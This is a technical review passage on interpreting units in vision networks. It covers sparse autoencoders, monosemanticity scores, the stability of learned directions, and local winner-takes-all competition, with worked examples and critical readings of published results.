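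The 80% figure overstates how readable units are, because the two new images were the ones that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. The researchers repeated the test on two networks with slightly less extreme images, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell sharply when the examples were photographs, and almost to chance when they were feature visualizations. The units that people read best in the easy test were not necessarily the most readable in the harder ones.

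Zimmermann and colleagues also tested whether units that are active on fewer images are easier to interpret, and found no meaningful relationship.

Applying this test to all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel therefore developed an automated score in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024). The score correlates well with the human results, and a new experiment with people supported its predictions. According to the project's website, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, the score also reproduces the 2023 ranking of the networks.

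*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) later introduced automated measures of how clear the common theme of a unit's example images is and of whether the images contain several distinct themes. User studies compared both measures with human perception. The measures can show which units are hard to read, but they don't give the researcher anything better to label.

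### Learning directions with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder searches for directions that are each active on only a few images but together reproduce the layer's activations. The original network stays fixed. The autoencoder takes the layer's activation vector **v** and computes

**z** = ReLU(**W**encᵀ(**v** − **b**)),

**v̂** = **W**decᵀ **z** + **b**,

where **v̂** is the reconstruction and **b** is a learned offset. Each number in **z** is the activation of one learned direction. The encoder weights **W**enc determine how active a direction is, and the matching row of the decoder weights **W**dec determines what it adds to the reconstruction. There are usually several times as many directions as units.

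Training minimises

‖**v** − **v̂**‖² + λ Σ |*z*ᵢ|.

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises activity, which pushes the autoencoder to represent each image with few directions. In the two-unit example, it could reconstruct a car's activations (0.7, 0.7) as 0.7 of the dog direction plus 0.7 of the lamp direction, making the second sum 1.4. Using the car direction alone reduces that sum to 1. A larger λ strengthens this pressure but leaves larger reconstruction errors.

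The same preference can produce a wrong reading. An image with a dog and a lamp has activations of (1, 1). Using the two correct directions gives a penalty of 2, while using 1.43 of the car direction gives a penalty of only 1.43, so the autoencoder would represent the image as a car.

Many recent autoencoders set the sparsity directly. A TopK autoencoder keeps the *K* highest activations in **z** and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some images can use more than *K* directions and others fewer. A Matryoshka autoencoder divides its directions into nested groups, and the smaller groups must also reconstruct the activations on their own.

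Learned directions start out unlabelled, but most methods for labelling units work on them too. CLIP-Dissect, for example, needs only one activation per image, which a direction also provides. The resulting labels need the same checks as unit labels.

### The monosemanticity score

Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measured how alike the images that activate a unit or direction are. Their monosemanticity score needs no labels. A separate image encoder, DINOv2, turns every image into a vector, and *s*ₙₘ is the cosine similarity between images *n* and *m*. The method then rescales the unit's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. If *ã*ₙ is the rescaled activation on image *n*, the score is

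MS = Σ *ã*ₙ *ã*ₘ *s*ₙₘ / Σ *ã*ₙ *ã*ₘ,

where both sums run over all pairs of different images. The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead. The paper's description and its reported scores of up to 1.00 fit the weighted average given here.

Suppose a unit's rescaled activations are 1 and 0.8 on two photographs of koalas and 0.1 on a photograph of a bus. The koala photographs have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to the bus photograph. The three pairs have weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.08, so the score is (0.72 + 0.01 + 0.008)/0.98, or about 0.75. If the unit were equally active on all three photographs, the score would be the plain average of the similarities, 0.37.

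To compare the score with human judgement, the researchers showed people the top 16 images for each of two units or directions and asked which set's images looked more alike and more focused on one thing. They collected three answers for each of 1,000 pairs. The majority answer matched the score for 56% of pairs when the scores differed by less than 0.1, and for 85% when they differed by between 0.4 and 0.5. For differences above 0.8, agreement was 100% according to the paper's table but 93.5% according to its text.

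The score therefore matches what people see in the top images, but images can share a concept without looking alike. A unit that responds to everything red has one clear meaning, yet it would score low because red cars and red flowers differ in other respects. The score favours narrow directions, such as one for close-up photographs of koalas.

### Scores for units and learned directions

Pach and colleagues trained autoencoders on the activations of a large CLIP vision transformer, with *K* set to 20. The table gives results for the network's final output of 768 numbers. Each cell shows the mean score, the best score and *R*², the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.

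| Number of directions | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.12 / 0.57 / 70.1% | 0.16 / 0.82 / 66.8% |
| 3,072 | 0.19 / 0.78 / 77.1% | 0.23 / 0.89 / 74.1% |
| 12,288 | 0.16 / 0.85 / 78.6% | 0.19 / 0.91 / 77.6% |
| 49,152 | 0.13 / 1.00 / 79.1% | 0.13 / 1.00 / 78.2% |

The raw units' mean and highest scores were both 0.01. About 90% of directions in the smallest Matryoshka autoencoder scored higher than the raw units. This autoencoder had no more directions than the layer had units, so the improvement doesn't depend on having more directions.

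The best scores are a poor guide to how well a typical direction scores. They rise with the size of the autoencoder partly because a larger one has more directions to choose from. The mean score peaks at only 0.23, at a size of 3,072, and then falls.

The comparison is also unfair to raw units. In these experiments, they are coordinates of the residual stream or of CLIP's final projection, which have no non-linearity of their own. Such coordinates are usually neither zero nor extreme, so after rescaling, most images have a moderate activation and almost every pair of images counts about equally. The score is then close to the average similarity of random pairs, whatever the top images look like. Consistent with this, raw units all scored about 0.01 with DINOv2 as the encoder and about 0.48 with CLIP, which gives higher similarities in general. The best mean for learned directions with CLIP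 was 0.63.

These results are good evidence for using learned directions in a transformer's residual stream or final projection. The experiments did not include ReLU channels or the hidden units of an MLP block, so they don't show that learned directions are better than either.

The researchers also tested whether learned directions affect a model's output. They inserted an autoencoder between CLIP and the language model in LLaVA, a system that answers questions about images. Raising the activation of a "pencil" direction made the system write about pencils when the image was blank, and lowering the activation of a "knife" direction made it stop mentioning knives in a photograph. In a larger test, they gave the system a blank image, asked for a one-word description, and fixed one direction at a time at a high activation. They then used CLIP to compare each answer with the direction's top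 images. The average similarity rose from 0.212 to 0.259. For images paired with their correct class names, it was 0.283.

### What the reconstruction loses

In the table above, the reconstruction misses between 21% and 33% of the variation in the activations. Some of the missing variation may affect the network's output, and no label can describe it. If a researcher replaces the activations with the reconstruction to test a direction, any change in the output may come from the reconstruction error. The simplest safeguard is to first measure the effect of the reconstruction alone.

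Choosing a level of sparsity involves a compromise. Pach and colleagues report the following results for a Matryoshka autoencoder. The caption describes the autoencoder as 16 times as wide as the layer, but the numbers match those for the version with 768 directions.

| *K* | Mean score | *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 31.3% |
| 10 | 0.19 | 60.6% |
| 20 | 0.16 | 66.8% |
| 50 | 0.07 | 74.9% |

With *K* = 1, the directions are easiest to interpret, but the reconstruction misses more than two thirds of the variation. Results from one setting may not hold in another, so a study of learned directions should report the layer, the number of directions and the sparsity.

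Some directions may also never activate. These dead directions waste capacity but are easy to find and remove. It is harder to tell whether an active direction reflects something in the network or an accident of training.

### Whether the same directions come back

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders several times on the same activations, changing only the random seed. They measured stability by matching each direction in one run to a direction in another to maximise the average cosine similarity. On DINOv2, with 2,000 directions, TopK autoencoders had an *R*² of 89.5% but a stability of only 0.54. The older ReLU version was more stable, at 0.71, with an *R*² of 83.9%. None of these autoencoders had dead directions.

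An average stability of about 0.5 could mean that half the concepts return and the other half are new, which is the researchers' rough reading, or that every direction has turned by 60 degrees. Either way, a label for one of these directions may describe something that another run wouldn't find.

Fel and colleagues tried to solve this by keeping the directions close to real data. They used *k*-means to summarise the activations as 32,000 typical points, and required every direction to be a weighted average of these points plus a small correction. This archetypal autoencoder reached a stability of 0.93 with almost the same *R*² as TopK, although some directions were dead.

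In June 2026, Brzozowski and Chung argued that the stability came from the starting point. Every archetypal run had started from the same directions, whereas the standard runs had started from random ones. They repeated the comparison on DINOv2 with the original study's example code and images. The table shows the average distance between matched directions in two runs, where 0 means identical.

| Autoencoder | Distance between runs | *R*² |
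|---|---|---|
| Standard, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 |
| Archetypal | 0.243 | 0.542 |
| Standard, same starting points as archetypal | 0.068 | 0.570 |

The standard autoencoder was the most stable of the three when it had the same starting points, so the archetypal constraint wasn't necessary for stability. When archetypal runs in a language model had different random starts, the distance between runs fell from 0.88 to 0.35 during training, compared with 0.17 for standard autoencoders. The constraint made the runs converge more slowly.

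The comparison on DINOv2 used only photographs of rabbits, and the researchers did not vary the settings. Their argument is still convincing, because starting runs from identical directions makes an analysis easier to repeat but doesn't test whether the data would lead runs with different starts to the same directions.

The archetypal constraint may have other benefits, a possibility Brzozowski and Chung leave open. Fel and colleagues also used collages of four objects to test whether an autoencoder learned a separate direction for each kind of object. On DINOv2, the best direction for each object identified it with an average accuracy of 94% for the archetypal autoencoder and 81% for TopK.

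Experiments on language models suggest that instability affects some directions much more than others. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found a large set of stable directions and a set of unstable ones that remained after longer training. In a language model with random weights, few directions were stable. Unstable directions can still receive plausible explanations, so a convincing label is not evidence that a direction will reappear. *Aligned Training* (2026), also by Brzozowski and Chung, made directions more stable by linking each direction's encoder and decoder weights, but this was also tested on language models.

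### When to use which

Single units are the better starting point in layers that apply a non-linearity to each unit, such as the convolutional layers of a ResNet or the hidden layer of an MLP block. They require no extra training, and together they make up the layer's full output. A researcher can switch one off without approximating the whole layer, and repeated runs of the labelling method examine the same units. If a unit's label passes the checks on new images, replacing the unit with a learned direction gains little.

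Learned directions are the better choice for a transformer's residual stream or final projection, where the coordinates are largely arbitrary. They are also worth trying in other layers when many of the units that matter to the output respond to unrelated things. The researcher needs enough images to train an autoencoder and must be able to tolerate an incomplete reconstruction of the layer's activations. They should train the autoencoder at least twice from different random starts and label only the directions that match closely across runs.

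For an MLP's hidden layer, the evidence doesn't yet favour either units or learned directions in general. A researcher could train an autoencoder with as many directions as the layer has units, label both sets by the same method, and compare how well the labels predict activations on held-out images. If the labels for the directions don't predict clearly better, the units are the simpler choice.

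## How to train a network whose units compete

Instead of searching a finished network for better directions, a researcher can train a new one whose units compete. The units in a layer form groups, and for each input only the one or few units with the strongest responses in each group stay active. Researchers hope that units in the same group will learn to respond to different images, so that each responds to a narrower range and is easier to label.

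### Classical competitive learning

Classical competitive learning, which dates from the 1970s and 1980s, uses neither labels nor an error signal. Each unit has weights that add up to 1, and its response is the weighted sum of its inputs. The unit with the largest response wins and outputs 1. The others output 0 and learn nothing. If the input consists of zeros and *n* ones, each of the winner's weights changes to

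*w*ᵢ + *g*(*x*ᵢ/*n* − *w*ᵢ),

where *g* is the learning rate. Suppose the winner has weights (0.2, 0.8), the input is (1, 0) and the rate is 0.1. The new weights are 0.2 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.28 and 0.8 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.8) = 0.72. The weights have moved a tenth of the way towards the input and still add up to 1. The unit's response to this input has risen from 0.2 to 0.28, so the unit is more likely to win on similar inputs. After ten wins in a row on the same input, the weights would be about (0.72, 0.28).

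With varied inputs, a unit's weights settle near the average of the inputs on which it wins. If the inputs fall into distinct groups, each unit tends to win on one group, much as in *k*-means. Otherwise, the result depends heavily on the starting weights and the order of the inputs. *SoftHebb* (Moraitis, Toichkin and colleagues, 2021) traces such models to Christoph von der Malsburg, whose 1973 model of the visual cortex had units that became selective for bars of a particular orientation.

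### Competition with backpropagation

The classical rule finds groups in the inputs whether or not they help with a task. Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2013), in *Compete to Compute*, instead put competition into networks trained by backpropagation, which calculates from the error at the output how each weight should change. They divided every competitive layer into blocks. In each block, the unit with the highest response passes that response to the next layer, and the others output zero:

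*y*ᵤ = *h*ᵤ if *h*ᵤ is the highest response in the block, and 0 otherwise.

In local winner-takes-all (LWTA), only the winner receives the error signal, and its weights can move away from the input as well as towards it. Suppose a unit with weights (0.2, 0.8) wins on the input (1, 0) with a response of 0.2, while a second unit's response is 0.18. If the gradient of the error with respect to the winner's output is 0.5, lowering that output would reduce the error. With a learning rate of 0.1, the winner's first weight becomes 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.15. The second unit now wins on this input, although its weights haven't changed.

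LWTA needs no ReLU or GELU because, as *Rethinking Bayesian Learning for Data Analysis* (2022) explains, the competition itself makes the layer non-linear. The layer only multiplies and adds for inputs that produce the same winners, but a different input can produce different winners. The table compares two ReLU units with an LWTA block of two.

| Responses | ReLU output | LWTA output |
|---|---|---|
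| 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 | 3 and 0 |
| 3 and −1 | 3 and 0 | 3 and 0 |
| −1 and −3 | 0 and 0 | −1 and 0 |

ReLU compares each response with zero, while LWTA compares the responses with each other. *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks* (Srivastava, Masci and colleagues, 2014) treats both as forms of local competition, along with maxout, which passes on only the highest value in a group. Maxout and max-pooling send that value through the same outgoing connections whichever unit it came from. In LWTA, each unit has its own outgoing connections, so the input to the next layer also depends on which unit won.

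Like ReLU, competition treats single units differently from arbitrary directions, so mixing the units changes what the layer computes. If two competing units have responses 3 and 1, LWTA outputs (3, 0). If we first rotate the responses by 45 degrees, apply the competition and then rotate back, we get (2, 2).

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network with three LWTA layers had a test error of 1.28%, compared with published results of 1.43% for ReLU and 1.30% for ReLU with dropout. Srivastava and colleagues also recorded which units won on at least 90% of the examples of each digit. Similar digits such as 3 and 8 shared more of these units than 1 and 2 did. The sets for different digits were much more alike before training, so training made the winners depend on the digit. This is evidence that groups of units specialise, but it doesn't show that any single unit has one meaning.

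In another experiment, the researchers trained networks on the digits 0 to 4 and then on 5 to 9. They restored the output layer from the first stage and tested the networks on 0 to 4 again. The error had risen from 1.55% to 6.12% with LWTA and from 1.30% to 16.63% with ReLU. In the LWTA networks, training on the new digits evidently disturbed fewer of the units used to recognise the old ones, although the LWTA result varied considerably between runs.

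### A layer with random winners

*Competing Mutual Information Constraints with Stochastic Competition-based Activations for Learning Diversified Representations* (2022) notes that in most LWTA networks, the unit with the highest response always wins. A stochastic LWTA layer instead samples the winner, favouring units with higher responses. *Stochastic Deep Networks with Linear Competing Units for Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2022) lists earlier uses of such layers, including compressing networks, resisting adversarial attacks and translating sign language. Panousis and Chatzis (2023) used them in *DISCOVER* to make vision networks easier to interpret. They chose to sample the winner because earlier studies had found that this consistently outperformed always picking the highest response.

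The layer has *K* units, split into *B* blocks of *U* units each, so *K* = *B* × *U*. Splitting the units into blocks adds no weights. Unit *u* of block *b* first computes a linear response to the input **x**:

*h*(*b*, *u*) = **w**(*b*, *u*) · **x**.

The softmax function then turns the responses in the block into probabilities of winning:

π(*b*, *u*) = exp(*h*(*b*, *u*)) / Σᵥ exp(*h*(*b*, *v*)),

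where the sum runs over all units *v* in the block. The layer draws one winner according to these probabilities. The winner outputs its response, and the others output zero.

Take a block of four units with responses of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1.

| Unit | Response | exp(response) | Probability of winning | Output if it wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.61 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.14 | 0.5 |
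| 4 | −1 | 0.37 | 0.03 | −1 |

The third column adds up to 12.12, and each probability is a unit's share of that sum. The first unit is the most likely winner, but another unit wins on 39% of draws.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between responses. Subtracting 10 from all four responses leaves the probabilities the same, but the first unit would then output −8 when it wins. A labelling method that ranks images by activation can then go wrong, because an image on which the unit wins with −8 ranks below every image on which it loses and outputs zero.

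### What the training objective rewards

The training objective has two parts. The first is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the odds in each block are from equal:

*D*(*b*) = Σᵤ π(*b*, *u*) ln[*U* π(*b*, *u*)].

Training minimises the sum of the two. Panousis and Chatzis write the objective with the signs reversed, as a quantity to maximise. In the example, the divergence is

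0.61 ln(2.44) + 0.22 ln(0.90) + 0.14 ln(0.54) + 0.03 ln(0.12) ≈ 0.37 nats,

where a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms. The divergence would be 0 if all four units had the same chance, and ln 4, or about 1.39, if one unit were certain to win.

The second part therefore penalises any decisive win, even a useful one. Suppose a block has two units, and half the images show dogs and the other half show lamps.

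| Who wins | Share of all wins | Divergence per image |
|---|---|---|
| Either unit, at random | 50% / 50% | 0 |
| Unit 1 on dogs, unit 2 on lamps | 50% / 50% | 0.69 |
| Unit 1 on every image | 100% / 0% | 0.69 |

The penalty is the same for perfect specialisation as for one unit that always wins. In general, the average divergence is the sum of two terms: the information that the winner's identity gives about the input, and the divergence of the block's average odds from equal odds. The penalty for perfect specialisation (second row) comes entirely from the first term, and the penalty for a permanent winner (third row) comes entirely from the second. A penalty on the average odds alone would therefore discourage a permanent winner without discouraging specialisation.

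Any specialisation must therefore come from the cross-entropy. The next layer has separate weights for each unit, so the signal it receives depends on which unit wins. If a unit that helps to identify lamps sometimes wins on a dog, the network is more likely to misclassify the dog. Training can reduce such errors by making the odds more decisive, but only as far as the gain in classification outweighs the penalty. The objective does not require the resulting division of images to match concepts that people can name.

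The relative weight of the cross-entropy and the divergence in the loss can matter a great deal. The small transformer that Panousis and Chatzis trained has 768 hidden units in each of its twelve MLP blocks. If the units compete in groups of 16, the network has 576 LWTA blocks, even when counting only the class token. At 0.37 nats each, their divergences would add up to 213 nats per image, while guessing among 1,000 classes gives a cross-entropy of only 6.9 nats. The published formula has no separate weight for the divergence, so anyone repeating the work should check how the code scales it. Training the same network without the divergence would show whether it helps or hinders specialisation.

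### Learning from a random choice

Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would change the output. Drawing the winning unit at random prevents this calculation, because a small change in the odds usually leaves the winner the same and occasionally replaces it with another unit. Panousis and Chatzis solve this problem with the straight-through version of the Gumbel-Softmax method.

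For each unit, the method draws a random number *V* between 0 and 1, turns it into noise, *g* = −ln(−ln *V*), and adds the noise to the logarithm of the unit's probability. The unit with the highest total wins. With this kind of noise, each unit's chance of winning equals its probability. In the example, the logarithms are about −0.50, −1.50, −2.00 and −3.50. If the four draws of *V* are 0.3, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, the totals are −0.68, 0.00, −1.63 and −2.82, so the second unit wins.

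The method also calculates a smooth version of this result. It divides the totals by a temperature, for which Panousis and Chatzis used 0.67, and applies softmax, which gives shares of about 0.25, 0.68, 0.06 and 0.01. In the forward pass, the network uses the actual result, in which the second unit outputs 1 and the others output 0. In the backward pass, it calculates gradients as if it had used the four shares instead of a single winner. These gradients are approximate, but they let the losing units learn from the error, which they can't do in the 2013 version.

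The network also draws winners at random when it classifies new images. Panousis and Chatzis ran each image through the network with four sets of draws and averaged the class scores. More draws did not improve the results.

### Adding competition to a transformer or convolutional network

DeiT is a family of vision transformers designed to train on less data than the original vision transformer. Panousis and Chatzis replaced the GELU in each MLP block with a stochastic LWTA layer and left the rest of the architecture unchanged. The LWTA layer splits the hidden responses at each position into groups, keeps one response per group and sets the rest to zero. A layer with 768 hidden units in groups of 16 therefore has 48 active units at each position.

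Units compete separately at each position, so a unit can win at one patch and lose at another. To label the units, Panousis and Chatzis used the activations at the class token, where every losing unit has an activation of zero.

The researchers trained the networks from scratch for 300 epochs. They turned off several kinds of data augmentation, such as mixing two training images, because these reduced the accuracy of the competitive networks, although they normally help DeiT. Training with competition produces a different network, and labels for its units don't apply to the units of an existing network, so the method can't explain a network that has already been trained.

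In a convolutional network, the units in a block are filters, each with its own activation map. *Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness* (2021) describes how the layer picks a winning map at every position. Only that map keeps its value there, so no two maps in a block are active in the same place.

However, few units are inactive across a whole image. In a ResNet-18, the last activation maps usually have 7 by 7 positions. If eight units competed at each position, with equal chances of winning and independent results across positions, the probability that a particular unit won nowhere would be (7/8)⁴⁹, or about 0.1%. Nearly every unit would be active somewhere on nearly every photograph, although only one in eight would be active at any given position. Averaging each map into one number would hide this sparsity.

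### Hard, soft and *k*-winner competition

Competition can take several other forms. The table shows what each would do with the responses from the earlier example.

| Rule | Output for responses 2, 1, 0.5 and −1 |
|---|---|
| Hard, all-or-nothing | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Hard, winner passes its response | 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| *k*-winner, with *k* = 2 | 2, 1, 0, 0 |
| Soft | 0.61, 0.22, 0.14, 0.03 |
| Stochastic | 2, 0, 0, 0 on 61% of draws |

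*Local Competition and Stochasticity for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021) calls the all-or-nothing output restrictive, because it passes on which unit won but not how strongly that unit responded. A *k*-winner rule keeps the *k* highest responses, which suits images in which several concepts appear together. A TopK sparse autoencoder applies the same rule to its learned directions. Winners can also be chosen randomly without softmax. *A learning framework for winner-take-all networks with stochastic synapses* (2017) describes a network that adds Gaussian noise to the units' inputs and selects the unit with the largest result.

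Soft competition divides the units' responses by a temperature τ and applies softmax, which gives every unit a share instead of choosing a single winner. Lowering τ makes the shares more unequal. In the example, the first unit's share is 0.34 when τ is 4, 0.61 when τ is 1 and 0.98 when τ is 0.25. At very low temperatures, soft competition is nearly the same as the hard, all-or-nothing rule.

SoftHebb combines soft competition with a learning rule that, like the classical one, uses no labels or backpropagation. Each weight changes by

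Δ*w*ᵢ = η *y* (*x*ᵢ − *u* *w*ᵢ),

where η is the learning rate, *u* is the unit's response and *y* is its share. Every unit learns from every input, but units with larger shares learn more. Moraitis and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, such a layer learns a model in which each input has one hidden cause and each unit represents one possible cause. This gives a mathematical reason for units to specialise. But a photograph of a dog on a sofa next to a lamp has no single cause, and the proof also assumes that the number of causes is known.

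In *Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback*, Journé, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) extended SoftHebb to several layers. They reversed the update for every unit except the most active one, so that those units' weights move away from the input. This pushes units apart directly, unlike the objective of Panousis and Chatzis. They trained each layer in turn with a single pass through the data, then trained an ordinary classifier on top.

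On CIFAR-10, a four-layer SoftHebb network reached 80.3% accuracy, compared with 84.0% for backpropagation. The best earlier result with hard competition was 72.2%, though from a two-layer network. But SoftHebb reached only 27.3% on ImageNet, so it isn't yet a realistic way to train a classifier for large collections of photographs.

### What can go wrong

In classical competitive learning, a unit whose starting weights are far from every input never wins and so never learns. One remedy is to let losing units learn too, at perhaps a tenth of the winner's rate. Another is to make a unit more sensitive each time it loses and less sensitive each time it wins.

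Backpropagation makes this problem less severe, because an inactive unit can start winning when training lowers a competitor's response. Srivastava and colleagues contrast this with ReLU, where a unit that is never active gets no training. Choosing winners at random also helps, as does the divergence from equal odds. Even so, in a block of two, a unit whose response is 10 below its competitor's wins only about once in 22,000 draws. Researchers should count how often each unit wins before labelling a layer, because CLIP-Dissect would return a word even for a unit that never wins. A unit that always wins is also a problem, because it behaves like a linear unit and the others in its block contribute nothing.

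Random winners also make the activations vary between runs. In the block with responses of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, the first unit has only a 0.61⁴, or about 14%, chance of winning all four passes. If a researcher records activations from a single pass, some of the differences between images will be due to chance. Multiplying each response by its probability of winning gives the unit's average output for a given layer input, although the draws in earlier layers still vary. The researcher can also average over many passes. The class scores vary too. For the smaller DeiT, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.10 percentage points with blocks of two and 0.45 with blocks of 24.

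Panousis and Chatzis report that competition made training up to 10% slower and that the common software libraries have no optimised version of these layers. Having fewer active units doesn't automatically save time, because the layer has to compute every response before choosing the winners. The researchers say that classifying an image takes a comparable amount of computation to an ordinary network. They presumably mean a single pass, since averaging four sets of draws requires repeating most of the calculation four times.

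### Why competition might make units easier to label

Panousis and Chatzis argue that competition encourages units to specialise in inputs with particular characteristics. Two units in a block can't both be active at the same position, so they can't both pass on the same information about it. A unit's weights adapt mainly to the inputs on which it wins. If those inputs have something in common, the unit should be easier to describe than one that is active on almost everything. A single prediction should also be easier to explain, because fewer units are active.

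This is a hypothesis, and there are good reasons to doubt it. In a block of 16, a unit wins on about 6% of images if all units win equally often. On ImageNet, that is about as many images as 62 classes contain, and those images don't have to be alike. A unit could win on both dogs and buses as long as the rest of the network could tell them apart. Units in different blocks don't compete, so they can still duplicate each other. Sparsity by itself may not help, since Zimmermann and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between how rarely a unit is active and how easily people can interpret it.

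Competition could make some labels less accurate. Suppose one unit responds to dogs and another in the same block responds to grass. For a photograph of a dog on grass, only one of them can be active at the class token. If the grass unit is active, the dog unit is not, even though the photograph shows a dog, so the label "dog" predicts the dog unit's activity less well.

Researchers could test whether competition within blocks makes units easier to label by training the same architecture with GELU, with LWTA blocks, and with a *k*-winner rule that keeps the same number of units active as LWTA but chooses them from the whole layer. If it does, labels for the LWTA units should predict activations on new images better than labels for units in either of the other two networks. If labels for the *k*-winner units predict activations equally well, the benefit comes from sparsity rather than from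 the blocks.

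## What competition gained and cost in trained vision networks

Panousis and Chatzis tested competition on much larger image collections than the handwritten digits used in 2013. In *DISCOVER*, they trained three vision networks with stochastic LWTA blocks, labelled the units with CLIP-Dissect, and compared the results with those for ordinary networks. Competition reduced accuracy only slightly and left a small, fixed number of units active for each image. But the experiments provide hardly any evidence that competition made the units easier to label.

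### Networks and procedure

Panousis and Chatzis trained DeiT-Tiny, with about 5 million weights, and DeiT-Small, with about 22 million, on ImageNet. They trained ResNet-18 on Places365, a combination that Oikarinen and Weng had used for CLIP-Dissect. Blocks contained between 2 and 24 units. The total number of units stayed the same, so larger blocks meant fewer winners.

The researcher first labels every unit in a layer. Then, for a new image, they list only the units that won their blocks, sort them by activation, and read their labels. With 16 units per block, the list for one layer of DeiT-Tiny always has 48 entries.

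### Accuracy and block size

| Units per block | DeiT-Tiny | DeiT-Small | ResNet-18 | Units active at each position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No competition | 72.2% | 77.0% | 52.25% | varies |
| 2 | 72.5% | 77.3% | 53.9% | 50% |
| 4 | – | – | 51.0% | 25% |
| 8 | 71.7% | – | 49.5% | 12.5% |
| 12 | – | 77.0% | – | 8.3% |
| 16 | 71.1% | 76.7% | – | 6.25% |
| 24 | 70.5% | – | – | 4.2% |

In all three networks, accuracy was highest with two units per block and fell as the blocks grew. ResNet-18 gives the fairest comparison between training with and without competition, because Panousis and Chatzis used the same data augmentation for both. Pairs of competing units raised its accuracy by 1.65 points, and blocks of eight lowered it by 2.75.

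The DeiT-Tiny baseline of 72.2% equals the figure published in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020), which introduced DeiT. That network was trained with the full set of augmentations, while the competitive versions were trained without several of them. An ordinary DeiT-Tiny trained without those augmentations would probably score lower, so a matched comparison might make competition look better.

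The DeiT-Small baseline has the opposite problem. Panousis and Chatzis trained it themselves and reached 77.0%, below the published 79.8%. Their competitive versions are within 0.3 points of their own baseline but 2.5 to 3.1 points below the published network. Missing augmentation probably explains much of the gap. When the DeiT developers trained a larger version, DeiT-Base, without two techniques that mix training images, its accuracy fell from 81.8% to 75.8%. Unless someone gets competitive networks to benefit from this augmentation too, choosing one over the published network means losing 2.5 to 3.1 points of accuracy.

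The loss of accuracy may depend more on how many units remain active than on their share. With blocks of 16 units, DeiT-Tiny has 48 winners at each position and lost 1.1 points. DeiT-Small is twice as wide, so it has 96 winners with the same block size, and it lost 0.3 points against its local baseline. DeiT-Tiny also has 96 winners when its blocks have eight units, and it lost 0.5 points in that setting. These differences are small, however, and DeiT-Small's accuracy with blocks of 16 had a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

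### Labels for output units

Panousis and Chatzis measured label quality by repeating Oikarinen and Weng's test on output units, whose correct labels are the class names. The table shows the share of units that received exactly the right name. The number after each network's name is its block size.

| Probe images | ResNet-50, ordinary | DeiT-Tiny, ordinary | DeiT-Tiny, 8 | DeiT-Tiny, 16 | DeiT-Small, 2 | DeiT-Small, 12 |
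|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 46.2% | 53.0% | 53.1% | 50.8% | 55.2% | 56.1% |
| Broden | 70.5% | 68.8% | 67.4% | 67.4% | 68.3% | 68.1% |
| ImageNet | 95.0% | 95.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| ImageNet and Broden | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.0% | 94.8% |
| Average, as printed | 76.78% | 78.00% | 78.05% | 78.30% | 78.70% | 78.65% |
| Average, recalculated | 76.78% | 78.00% | 78.05% | 77.25% | 78.53% | 78.65% |

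Two of the printed averages don't match the figures above them. The error matters for DeiT-Tiny with blocks of 16, which appears to beat the ordinary network but does worse. With 1,000 output units and four probe datasets, each network received 4,000 labels. Of these, 3,120 were correct for the ordinary DeiT-Tiny, 3,122 for blocks of eight and 3,090 for blocks of 16. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary DeiT-Small.

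The largest gain Panousis and Chatzis report on CIFAR-100 is about ten points, for a DeiT-Small trained with competition over an ordinary ResNet-50. An ordinary DeiT-Tiny is already 6.8 points better than the ResNet-50, so most of the gain probably comes from using a transformer. They also report a gain of about seven points for DeiT-Tiny with blocks of eight, but competition can account for 0.1 points of that.

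Even a clear improvement would have revealed little about competing units, because the test examines the output layer, which has no LWTA blocks. Competition in earlier layers might change how the class scores vary across images, but the test does not measure whether the competing units have clear meanings.

### Labels for hidden units

In another experiment, Panousis and Chatzis labelled units in the last MLP block of DeiT-Tiny. They used two text encoders, CLIP and MPNet, to measure how similar each label was to a "ground truth" class name. The table gives both similarities for five of their eight combinations of images and words.

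| Probe images, concept set | Ordinary, SoftWPMI | Blocks of 16, SoftWPMI | Blocks of 16, cubed cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 3,000 words | 0.623 / 0.169 | 0.665 / 0.190 | 0.670 / 0.184 |
| ImageNet, 20,000 words | 0.613 / 0.176 | 0.646 / 0.193 | 0.652 / 0.190 |
| ImageNet, class names | 0.585 / 0.178 | 0.585 / 0.184 | 0.584 / 0.184 |
| Broden, 20,000 words | 0.634 / 0.178 | 0.647 / 0.182 | 0.661 / 0.155 |
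| ImageNet and Broden, 20,000 words | 0.630 / 0.182 | 0.633 / 0.188 | 0.673 / 0.143 |

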